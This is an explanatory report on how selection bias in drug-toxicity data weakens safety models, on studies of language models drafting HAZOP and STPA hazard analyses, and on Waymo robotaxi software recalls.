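| Survivors | 1 | 4 | 20% |

A safety model trained only on the compounds that were not rejected would estimate the risk of toxicity at 20%. If a generative model then proposed 100 similar compounds and nobody screened them, about 60 would be toxic rather than the predicted 20.

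As with other sampling biases, more data of the same kind would not correct the estimate. The odds of toxicity among the survivors are

survivors' odds = true odds × (survival rate of toxic compounds / survival rate of safe ones)

which here is 60/40 × (1/60)/(4/40) = 1/4, or one toxic compound for every four safe ones. The number of compounds does not appear in the formula. If chemists screened 10,000 compounds in the same way, 500 would survive and 100 of those would be toxic, which is still 20%. Better screening would make the error worse, because the more reliably chemists spot toxic compounds, the safer the structure looks in the data.

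Developers usually check a model on a held-out test set, which is data they keep out of training. If they held out 100 of the 500 survivors, about 20 would be toxic, as the model predicted.

Lenders face the same problem because they learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that kept retraining its model on the applicants it had accepted. The model seemed to approve loans with a default rate of about 1.4% when it was evaluated on accepted applicants, but the rate was about 21% on a representative set of applicants.

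### When statistics can fill the gap

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can find out whether that person would fail to return.

Without further assumptions, the data give only a range for the true risk. In the invented example, the 95 discarded compounds could all be safe or all be toxic, so the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 96%. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains how to calculate such bounds for an AI system that would grant loans that human officers refused.

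A single figure requires stronger conditions. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, list three:

- **Known selection probabilities:** researchers know, or can estimate, how likely each kind of compound was to be tested and reported.
- **No hidden reasons:** among compounds with the same recorded features, the choice of which to test had nothing to do with toxicity.
- **Some chance for every kind:** no relevant kind of compound was certain to be left out.

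To see how the correction works, suppose a cheap early test splits the 100 compounds into 80 that fail it, of which 56 are toxic, and 20 that pass, of which 4 are toxic. The company keeps 10 of the 80 and 5 of the 20 at random. On average, 7 of the 10 and 1 of the 5 will be toxic. Each compound kept from the first group stands for 8, and each from the second stands for 4, so the estimated risk is

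(7 × 8 + 1 × 4) / (10 × 8 + 5 × 4) = 60/100

which is correct. But if the chemists picked the 10 on an unrecorded hunch and only 3 were toxic, the same calculation would give 28%. And if the company discarded all 80 compounds that failed, it would have five survivors, one of them toxic, as in the first example. As in training, weighting cannot help with a group that has no results.

A strict safety rule produces that last situation. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) likewise warn that standard corrections often fail even when the experts used no hidden information. Differences between experts can help, for example if one company tests compounds that another rejects. But *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the assumptions needed to get an exact figure this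 way overly strong.

Random retention avoids most of these difficulties. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of the loans the company had chosen to make.

The random sample also let them test other remedies. Reweighting the accepted applicants reduced the share of bad loans among those a new model would approve from 23.9% to only 23.5%. Their own method, which adds carefully chosen rejected applicants with estimated outcomes, reduced it to 22.1%. Treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter gave the worst results of the ten approaches. The equivalent for drugs would be to label every discarded compound toxic, which would be wrong for 36 of the 95 in the invented example.

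### Skewed results in drug databases

The closest equivalent to Monedo's experiment would be to test randomly chosen rejected compounds for toxicity. The evidence from drug data is less direct. It shows that the available results are skewed and that models trained on them become skewed in the same way.

Publication adds a second round of selection. *Occurrence of "Natural Selection" in Successful Small Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that published accounts of drug projects disclose only a small proportion of the molecules made and may favour the better ones. ChEMBL, a public database of how strongly compounds act on proteins, draws on these accounts. According to *The pursuit of accurate predictive models of the bioactivity of small molecules*, active compounds outnumbered inactive ones for 58% of the proteins in one version of ChEMBL, inactive compounds outnumbered active ones for 31%, and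 only 11% had balanced data.

Smajić, Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Differences in the Performance of Machine Learning Models for Off-Targets*, measured how this affects safety models. An off-target is a protein that a drug is not meant to affect, so activity there is a warning of side effects. Public data on off-targets include few inactive compounds. The public database ChEMBL had 1,391 active compounds and 13 inactive ones for the serotonin 2B receptor. The drug company Roche's own data contain mostly inactive compounds, because its chemists try to avoid activity on these proteins.

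The group compared models trained on each source, using the four proteins with enough public data. Adding up the results gives:

| Training data | Active compounds found in public test data | Inactive compounds wrongly flagged in company test data |
|---|---|---|
| Public (ChEMBL) | 253 of 312 | 49 of 80 |
| Roche | 1 of 312 | 3 of 80 |

The Roche models missed nearly every hazard in the public test data, and the public models raised false alarms on most of the company's harmless compounds. Which way a model errs depends on who selected its training data and why. A model becomes too cautious when negative results are missing from that data and too lenient when toxic compounds are missing.

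The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting compounds by outcome, because the two sources also contain different kinds of molecules. For three of the four proteins, the Roche models still ranked active compounds above inactive ones better than chance, so a lower warning threshold would have caught more of the active compounds.

Models may also learn chemists' habits instead of chemistry. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, trained a model to guess which of 1,815 authors had published a molecule. The right name was among its top five guesses 60% of the time. They then predicted whether molecules were active using only those guesses and the name of the protein. These predictions scored 0.652, where 0.5 is chance, and a model given the structure scored 0.656. The guesses still carry a lot of information about structure, so this does not prove that ordinary models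 rely on authorship. If they do, the shortcut may fail on a generated molecule, which has no human author whose usual targets could hint at its activity.

Some researchers are trying to supply the missing negative examples. *InertDB as a generative AI-expanded resource of biologically inactive small molecules* adds 64,368 AI-generated compounds, presumed inactive, to 3,205 that its developers selected from test records. The collection could reduce false alarms, but it adds no results for compounds that chemists rejected as toxic.

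### Generators that exploit a predictor's errors

A generative design model can make gaps in a predictor's data more dangerous, because developers often train it to produce molecules that the predictor scores highly. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, measured this effect at the drug company AstraZeneca. Their predictor estimated how strongly molecules block EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. They trained it on 800 examples and checked it against a stronger model trained on 36,220.

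The generator's scores from the small predictor improved, but its scores from the stronger model did not rise with them. The small predictor overestimated potency by about 0.9 units on average, where one unit is a tenfold difference, and the gap grew as training continued. Giving uncertain predictions less influence on training raised the share of true hits from 0.5 to 0.75 in the best case, though no laboratory test confirmed them.

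This experiment concerned potency, not toxicity, and the 800 examples were a random subset of the larger set, so the gap between the models came from having fewer examples. Data that leaves out compounds rejected as toxic could be harder to handle, because a predictor trained on many compounds that passed can be both confident and wrong. A generator rewarded for low predicted toxicity might then favour the classes of compounds whose toxic members chemists had discarded.

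Safety benchmarks for generated molecules can have the same gap as the training data. *MolSafeEval* (2026) tested 28 generators and found safety concerns, but its method depends on information about molecules already known to be hazardous, so it would probably miss a hazard that chemists avoided and never documented.

### The REGARD proposal

In November 2026 Dunn and Beltran proposed REGARD (Reassessing Evidence, Guardrails, and Authority for Responsible Discovery), a procedure for deciding how far to trust a safety model when generative AI changes the compounds it must assess. It starts from the fact that a rule against a suspect structure kept toxic compounds out of development and also kept their results out of the model's training data. Dropping the rule removes a protection that the model lacks the evidence to replace.

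They split the difference between a model's measured error and its error in the new use into three parts:

error in new use − measured error = effect of new biological conditions + effect of new kinds of compounds + effect of past selection

The formula is only a way of keeping accounts, since the surviving data can't give the size of each part without further evidence. REGARD deals with the last part through two separate questions:

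| Question | It applies if | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence depleted? | Past safety screening removed much of the relevant outcome data | Test compounds of the affected kind, or limit what the model may decide |
| Is a safeguard displaced? | The old rule gave credible protection that nothing adequate now provides | Keep the rule, or show that another method covers the same risk |

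The answer to either question is "yes" only if the new process also brings back the affected kind of compound to a significant degree and the model's output substantially affects decisions. Either problem can occur without the other. If a company can't tell whether one of these conditions holds, the answer may remain unknown, and a "no" does not mean a compound is safe.

To judge how much a generative model changes the compounds being proposed, a company needs records of what its chemists proposed in the past, as well as what they tested. In Dunn and Beltran's hypothetical example, 8% of past proposals had a suspect feature, but only 1% of the compounds that reached full testing did. A new generator includes the feature in 15% of its proposals. That is less than twice the past rate, but a company that kept only its test results would calculate a fifteenfold increase.

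Their heart example shows how a company can replace an old rule without losing its protection. Drugs that block an ion channel called hERG can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, so developers screen for this effect. Verapamil blocks hERG but carries a low risk because it also blocks a calcium channel. A newer approach, CiPA, combines measurements of several channels with computer models, human heart cells and electrocardiograms. Dunn and Beltran argue that developers should judge such a replacement by how well it covers the danger to patients, not by how often it agrees with the hERG rule.

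REGARD remains untested. The article contains no new data, and its examples do not show that dropping a safeguard has caused a safety failure. Dunn and Beltran propose a trial in which two decision procedures assess the same compounds with the same safety model and budget, but only one uses the history of past exclusions. They would start with liver injury and repeat the trial for heart risks. If the history did not meaningfully help, they say, developers should narrow or drop the extra requirements. Even a successful trial would leave a practical problem, because many companies never recorded why they abandoned a compound.

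### Testing what chemists rejected

A company can reduce this gap in the training data by deliberately testing rejected compounds or by using mechanistic assays, which are laboratory tests for a specific way of causing harm, such as damage to the cell's energy supply. These tests could also identify useful compounds that chemists rejected because of a mistaken rule.

In Dunn and Beltran's liver example, researchers applied two laboratory tests to 51 compounds that a drug company had abandoned because of liver toxicity. A test on a standard line of liver cells flagged 23, and one on small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue flagged 33. Together, the tests flagged 38 and missed 13. All 51 compounds were suspected of toxicity, so the results can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. For most of them, nobody knows whether they would have harmed patients, and testing them in people to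 find out could be unethical.

A useful programme may also need many compounds. To estimate a true risk of 60% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, a company would have to test about 92 randomly chosen compounds for each suspect structure (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1²). Chemists would first have to make any that they had rejected before synthesis, and some syntheses would fail. When Monedo lent to a random sample of applicants, it had about 530 more bad loans than it would have expected from the same number of applicants it chose itself.

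Companies hold many negative results, but commercial secrecy discourages them from sharing the data. Smajić and colleagues suggest sharing models trained on the confidential data instead, which would pass on some of the information without revealing individual compounds. These models would still have no training data on compounds that no company has tested.

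## Language models asked to list hazards

Safety engineers look for hazards before anyone uses a system, and some now ask a language model to draft a list of them. If the model omits a hazard and nobody adds it, the design will have no protection against it. Tests and data specifications based on the list will omit it too.

### How HAZOP and STPA work

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant diagram section by section. It combines each quantity, such as flow or pressure, with guidewords such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late". Each combination, such as "no flow", is a possible deviation, for which the team records causes, consequences and safeguards on a worksheet.

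Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks at how people, software and machines control one another, because a system can cause harm even when every part works as designed. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent those hazards.
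2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process.
3. Check each control action, such as a command to a machine, for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur.

Suppose a portable water unit has a pump that adds 50 milligrams of chlorine a second to a 1,000-litre tank. The target is 2 milligrams per litre, so the controller should stop the pump after 40 seconds. The hazard is water with more than 3 milligrams per litre, which the tank reaches after 60 seconds. STPA checks the command "stop the pump" for four kinds of error:

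| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller never stops the pump | Chlorine keeps rising |
| Given when unsafe | It stops the pump while untreated water is still arriving | Germs survive |
| Wrong time or order | It stops the pump more than 20 seconds late | Too much chlorine |
| Wrong duration | It holds the pump off too briefly | The same water gets a second dose |

The third row requires the pump to stop within 60 seconds of starting, a constraint engineers can test. They then look for reasons it might run longer, such as a dirty sensor reading low or an operator leaving the pump in manual mode. In this unit, a dip in the generator's voltage also restarts the controller and resets its timer. If that happens 30 seconds into a dose, the pump runs for 70 seconds in total and the water ends up with 3.5 milligrams per litre.

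Hazard analysis is slow but can be worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, analysing the reliability of a service. They found defects and concluded that fixing them at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

### Familiar hazards and peculiar ones

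Published analyses probably describe dirty sensors many times, because many plants have them, but they can't describe the timer in a unit whose software is new. A model trained on these analyses has no earlier example of the timer to copy, though it might still work out the danger if someone describes how the controller restarts.

Published records of failures are also incomplete. Reporting bias hides many near misses. Siddique (2026, *The Competence Shadow*) points out that companies usually keep their incident databases private because they fear liability and want to protect their intellectual property. Models might therefore list the hazards common to a type of system and miss those specific to one design.

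*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that models and experts identified in research on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name the same limitations as each other, while the experts named different, complementary ones. If the same is true of hazard lists, asking five models will add less than asking five engineers. The overlap between models could come from shared training text or from similar training methods.

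### Comparisons with experts

Two papers for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026 tested models on early design work. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used a model to analyse a portable water production system. Their prompts split the task into steps, included worked examples and told the model to reason through each part. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues present the model as an aid to the early stages of hazard identification and advise caution elsewhere.

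Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared model-written hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with those of experienced engineers. Seldon concluded that models could help document work, trace requirements back to hazards and pass on knowledge, but could not replace human experts. Neither abstract reports how many hazards the models found or missed, so both are weak evidence about omissions.

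In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone on STPA and on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in linked tasks can combine to cause harm. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept closer to the requested format. Neither model treated the system as a whole or followed up on its answers to earlier prompts. Failing to follow up is a serious weakness when a model is used for STPA, because each step builds on the one before.

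Similarity to an expert's analysis can be a poor guide to quality. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same standard prompt and the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most, averaging 34.3 scenarios per worksheet, so about 7 to 13 of these were valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards and suggested few other kinds of protection.

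The share of valid entries in a model's list, even when high, does not measure how much the model missed. If a system has 100 unsafe control actions and a model lists 50, of which 40 are correct, then 80% of the list is correct but the model has missed 60 unsafe control actions.

The largest comparison, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,000 car industry cases that certified engineers had analysed under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. Every case concerns the same fault, a car that produces drive force when it should not, but the road, weather, speeds and nearby people vary. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, analysed 1,000 of the cases after seeing three solved examples for each.

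Every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The models were much worse at explaining how the fault would lead to an accident in the given situation, with a best score of 0.20. They often left out a bend, a slippery surface, poor visibility or the surrounding traffic. A language model did the scoring, and on a sample of 180 outputs its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers.

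The models were also poor at rating risk. The standard sets a risk level based on severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily people can avoid harm. The levels run from QM, which needs no special safety measures, through A, B and C to D. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A few simple rules based on facts such as road type and speed beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

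Developers have replaced many of the models in these studies. GPT-4o is several generations old, and OpenAI and Google have released newer models than those in Wu's test. Current models may therefore have lower error rates than these studies reported, though the problem of missing context persisted in models much newer than GPT-4o.

The first studies used ChatGPT. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had it apply STPA to a car's emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand. It did poorly alone and better with specialised prompts and human help. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked it to analyse a generic satellite. Thomas did this because teams were already using ChatGPT on safety-critical systems and he could find no careful studies of how well it did. Sujan, Slater and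 Crumpton (2025), in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, worked through examples interactively with ChatGPT and Google's models and considered them helpful to analysts.

### Other explanations for missed hazards

A vague prompt can cause a model to omit a hazard even when its training data covers that hazard. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, warns that a single request such as "list hazards" often produces inconsistently structured output that engineers can't easily trace or review.

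In a 2025 test, researchers gave six models 100 descriptions of machinery hazards and asked how much protection each hazard required, from class a to class e, the highest. Without the standard's rules in the prompt, models missed some class e hazards, which are rare but dangerous. When the prompt included the rules, every model was at least 99% accurate and found every class e case. The models had the same training data throughout, so the prompt explains the difference. However, the descriptions stated each hazard along with its severity, frequency and avoidability, so the test did not measure how well models find new hazards.

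More elaborate prompts do not always help. When Wu and colleagues asked models to write out their reasoning, the share of level A to C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. An engineer who trusted those ratings would have left out safety measures that the cars needed.

The model may also have lacked the relevant facts. In one of Wu's examples, the engineers described a car going downhill towards a vehicle 33 metres ahead, and the model left out both the slope and the distance. The scenario printed in the paper gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have had no way to know the road sloped.

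Giving the model more details may reduce this problem. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* applied STPA and another method to robots that help people take apart electric-car batteries. The best results came from GPT-4.1 with access to relevant documents and a database of linked facts. This setup scored 92 for hazard recall, the share of known hazards found. However, a search system can retrieve a design document that explains the chlorine pump's timer only if someone has written one.

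Narrow instructions can also make a model leave out a danger it would otherwise report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written descriptions of medical scans. Each included a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models almost always reported the life-threatening one. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

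Shin calls this difference the inattentional gap, after experiments in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. For each case in which a model reports the danger when asked an open question,

gap = 1 − (1 if it also reports the danger under the narrow instruction, 0 if it does not)

The model's gap is the average over those cases. The average excludes any danger that the model fails to report even when asked openly, which separates suppression from inability.

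Newer models differed widely. On 24 of the medical cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding in its valid answers to narrow instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, even when Shin forbade it to mention anything else. Narrow instructions had a weaker effect in 36 driving scenarios, where the dangers were more obvious.

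The same thing could happen in hazard analysis, because HAZOP and STPA split the work into narrow questions. A model asked only what happens if the chlorine pump stops late might not mention that someone stores acid next to the chlorine, even if the description includes this. Shin did not test hazard analysis, where a model must also infer dangers that the description leaves out.

Missing training data is still only a suspected cause of the omissions, because the comparisons with experts do not separate hazards peculiar to a design from familiar hazards that take as much reasoning to find. Researchers could test this cause directly by giving a model a complete design and an open-ended question, then comparing how often it misses each kind of hazard.

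### The competence shadow

An incomplete AI list may also change what the engineer looks for. Siddique calls this effect the competence shadow and describes four causes:

- **Framing:** the AI's categories make hazards outside them harder to think of.
- **Attention:** engineers spend most of their time checking what the AI listed instead of looking for what it missed.
- **Confidence:** engineers are more likely to drop a hazard that the AI did not list.
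- **Time:** managers see the AI finish a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule.

Siddique turns this into a formula. Suppose an AI finds a share *a* of the hazards, an engineer working alone finds a share *h*, and an engineer who reviews the AI's draft keeps a fraction *s* of that ability. If the engineer's chance of finding a hazard does not depend on whether the AI missed it, then

share found = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*

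Siddique assumes that four factors each reduce the engineer's ability to find hazards: framing to 80% of its original level, attention to 30%, confidence to 70% and the shorter schedule to 60%. Multiplying these gives the fraction of ability that remains, *s* ≈ 0.10. If the model finds a share *a* = 0.65 of the hazards and the engineer's share would normally be *h* = 0.85, the pair finds 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 68%, fewer than the engineer would find alone.

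Siddique compares this with three other ways of working:

| Workflow | What people and the AI do | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI writes a draft and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| AI for paperwork | Engineers do the analysis and the AI formats and cross-checks it | 84% |
| Independent | Three engineers and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst merges the results | 88% |
| Human first | An engineer finishes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

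The independent workflow has three engineers and the AI-first workflow has only one, which exaggerates the difference between them. With three engineers in each, Siddique's formulas give 73% of hazards found for the AI-first workflow and 88% for the independent workflow. With one engineer in each, they give 68% and 84%. The independent workflow does better in both cases, but with one engineer it is no better than the 85% that the engineer finds without AI.

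Siddique acknowledges that none of these numbers come from measurements of safety engineers. The result depends heavily on *s*. If reviewing a draft had no effect on the engineer, the AI-first workflow would find 95% of the hazards. It finds more than the engineer alone when *s* is above about 0.67. Siddique also puts the AI's share needed to match the engineer at 74%, but the formula gives 84%.

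The evidence that such effects exist is stronger than the evidence of their size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Neither experiment involved hazard analysis.

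In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026), Alexander, a senior lecturer at the University of York, argues that hazard analysis is valuable mainly for the insight engineers gain while doing it, and that nobody can judge that insight from the finished document. This objection would apply even if an AI-written list were complete. An engineer who works out why the chlorine pump might stop late learns how its timer restarts. That knowledge could help a year later, when someone proposes a different generator, but an engineer who only approved the AI's list may not have it.

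### Breadth, speed and a second check

The opposing argument is that people miss hazards too, and many teams do no hazard analysis at all. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, and they used it to help merge these into 50 distinct ones. Without a systematic search, they would not have thought of some of them, such as the app sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. The list is broad, but they did not compare it with an expert's, so the test does not show how many hazards the model missed.

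Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even a mediocre AI can be useful as a second check. Radpour was responding to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, which tested models on 404 laboratory scenarios and concluded that they were far from reliable enough. According to Radpour, none passed 70% on hazard identification. But a tired researcher may overlook a danger that the AI mentions, since the AI does not get tired or grow used to bad habits. The chance that both miss a hazard is

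joint miss rate = (human miss rate) × (AI miss rate on hazards that the human misses)

Suppose an engineer misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 6%. But if the AI misses 90% of the hazards that the engineer misses, adding the AI only reduces the share missed from 20% to 18%. Independence is plausible for slips caused by tiredness, but less plausible for a hazard peculiar to a new design, which neither the engineer nor the AI has seen before.

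Experience with software shows why engineers should not assume that errors are independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

The same paper has medical evidence for and against pairing people with models. On 2,133 cases, doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. This suggests that a person and a model make a better pair than two models. But a review of many studies found that teams of people and AI did not reliably beat the better of the two working alone.

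Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, warn that engineers can trust a model too much or reject useful output without good reason. False alarms usually do less harm than missed hazards, as Radpour argues, but someone still has to check a list of a thousand items. If that uses up the time meant for independent analysis, the attention problem that Siddique describes returns.

### Safeguards

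The simplest safeguard is for engineers to finish their own analysis before they see the AI's, and to keep their list from the AI at first, because models can copy people too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* reports on 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a model and a doctor each listed possible diagnoses. The model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Siddique's 90% for the human-first workflow assumes that the engineer's list reduces the AI's ability to find new hazards by 30%. If the AI found nothing beyond that list, the figure would fall to the engineer's own 85%.

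*Complementary Vulnerabilities* also proposes that each hospital measure how much its clinicians' errors overlap with a model's before adopting the model. An engineering company could run the same test on old projects whose hazards came to light later. It would need to choose projects absent from the model's training data, or the test would measure the model's memory.

Structured prompts can prevent a model from skipping part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool its authors built, which creates four empty entries for every control action, one for each of the four kinds of error. The model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why the entry doesn't apply. If the chlorine controller has only two actions, starting and stopping the pump, the tool creates eight entries.

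This guarantees that the model processes every entry, but the entries can still miss hazards because the model also writes the control structure, and any control action it omits there gets no entries. The structure could also leave out the generator, whose voltage dips cause the pump to stop late. An engineer therefore needs to check the control structure before the tool fills in the rest. Fraunhofer IKS builds such checkpoints into its Hazard Identification Tool, in which an engineer leads the work and the model has a restricted role.

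An open-ended review can catch dangers that narrow, structured questions miss. Shin gave a second model 24 narrow reports that had each left out a dangerous finding, along with the original descriptions, and told it to look for critical omissions. The model caught every omission, but it also raised false alerts on 3 of 24 cases that had no second danger. The task was easier than finding an unknown hazard because the original descriptions contained the missing findings.

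Models may be much worse at noticing what a document lacks. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well language models find faults in engineering requirements, which state what a system must do. The models missed a median of 89% of correctness faults and were also highly unreliable at finding completeness faults. A model's approval is therefore not good evidence that a hazard list is complete.

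Engineers can also analyse the AI tool itself for hazards. Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their tool and found several, including a model call that nobody logs, a report that goes out with errors unresolved, and a system description that someone has altered to mislead the model. The tool now logs every call, along with the model and settings used. It also blocks PDF and email reports until automatic checks find no errors, unless an engineer gives a written reason.

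These controls make an analysis easier to audit, but they can't show that it is complete. The automatic checks flag problems such as vague wording, missing links and standards that the tool can't verify, but an analysis could pass them all without mentioning the timer. In tests with models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so a long list doesn't by itself show that an analysis is thorough. The results also depend on the quality of the models. When the tool analysed itself, a pair of strong models identified all eight rules that Tetteh and colleagues had written for managing such tools, while a weaker pair identified three.

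Other safeguards test whether people still understand the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes several exercises for people who make safety decisions about advanced AI, which would also suit other systems. In one, people spend 90 minutes applying HAZOP guidewords without automated help, looking for problems that nobody has recorded. In another, an expert plants two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis, and the decision-maker has to find them without knowing how many there are. In a third, an expert reveals a change to the system, such as a new model version, and the decision-maker predicts how its hazards will shift. An engineer who had only approved an AI's analysis of the chlorine unit would probably struggle to predict how a new generator would affect the timer.

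## Robotaxis, school buses and generated driving scenes

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. When it decides that its software has a safety defect, it must report the defect to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and recall the software. A robotaxi recall usually means an update or new limits on where the cars drive. In its recalls over school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, Waymo left the report form's field for the cause of the defect blank, although it described elsewhere on the form what the cars did wrong. It does not mention a gap in training data in any of the three reports.

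### The school-bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for such a bus and then drove on before the arm folded back. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behaviour to two parts of the software that worked badly together.

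One part of Waymo's software keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and had been in use for some time without causing this problem. The other part predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo changed the prediction method in a release dated 20 August 2025. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and then prioritized clearing the way over staying still.

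The defect therefore appeared because the software changed. A data gap could still have contributed, for example if Waymo trained or tested the new prediction method on too few stopped buses, but the filing contains no evidence of this. Waymo found the fault by monitoring cars on the road, so its checks before the release had not prevented it.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often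 the cars fail to stop.

The query does not establish that the fix failed. The later incidents could come from the original fault or a different one, and NHTSA is still trying to determine their causes, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents in Austin, Texas, including two from January 2026, and has not yet determined a probable cause.

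Stopped school buses are also a poor example of a rare condition. Austin's school district alone documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it judged that the incident it was examining had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week.

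### Floods, closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's other recalls concern a variety of situations:

| Recall | Situation | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (25E-034) | Chains, gates and similar barriers | Cars hit them; no cause given | Newer software |
| May 2026 (26E026) | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | Cars may slow for deep water but not stop | Limits on driving in risky weather and places, with a final fix to follow |
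| July 2026 (26E035) | Freeway construction zones | The software put other hazards first, failed to recognise the zone, or both | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 (26E086) | Closed freeway lanes | Cars may enter a closed lane and keep going | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | A car followed an officer's directions and crashed after something obstructed the officer | Software update |

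The flood recall followed an incident in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, when an empty car drove into standing water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit (The Next Web, 2026). In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. Since the car had detected the water but responded wrongly, examples of the correct response might have done more to prevent the incident than more pictures of floods. Three weeks later, the regulator, NHTSA, noted in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the final remedy was still in development.

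At least some of the construction-zone incidents happened partly because the cars failed to recognise closures. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that they had not recognised. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Too few examples of closures in the training data could explain a failure to recognise them, but so could an out-of-date map, a badly placed sign or a threshold set too high, and Waymo does not say in the filing which was the cause.

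Five of the Phoenix cars made the mistake on the same day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Robotaxis share the same software, so they tend to repeat the same error at a confusing set of cones, whereas human drivers react in different ways. One unusual road layout can therefore cause a cluster of incidents in a single night.

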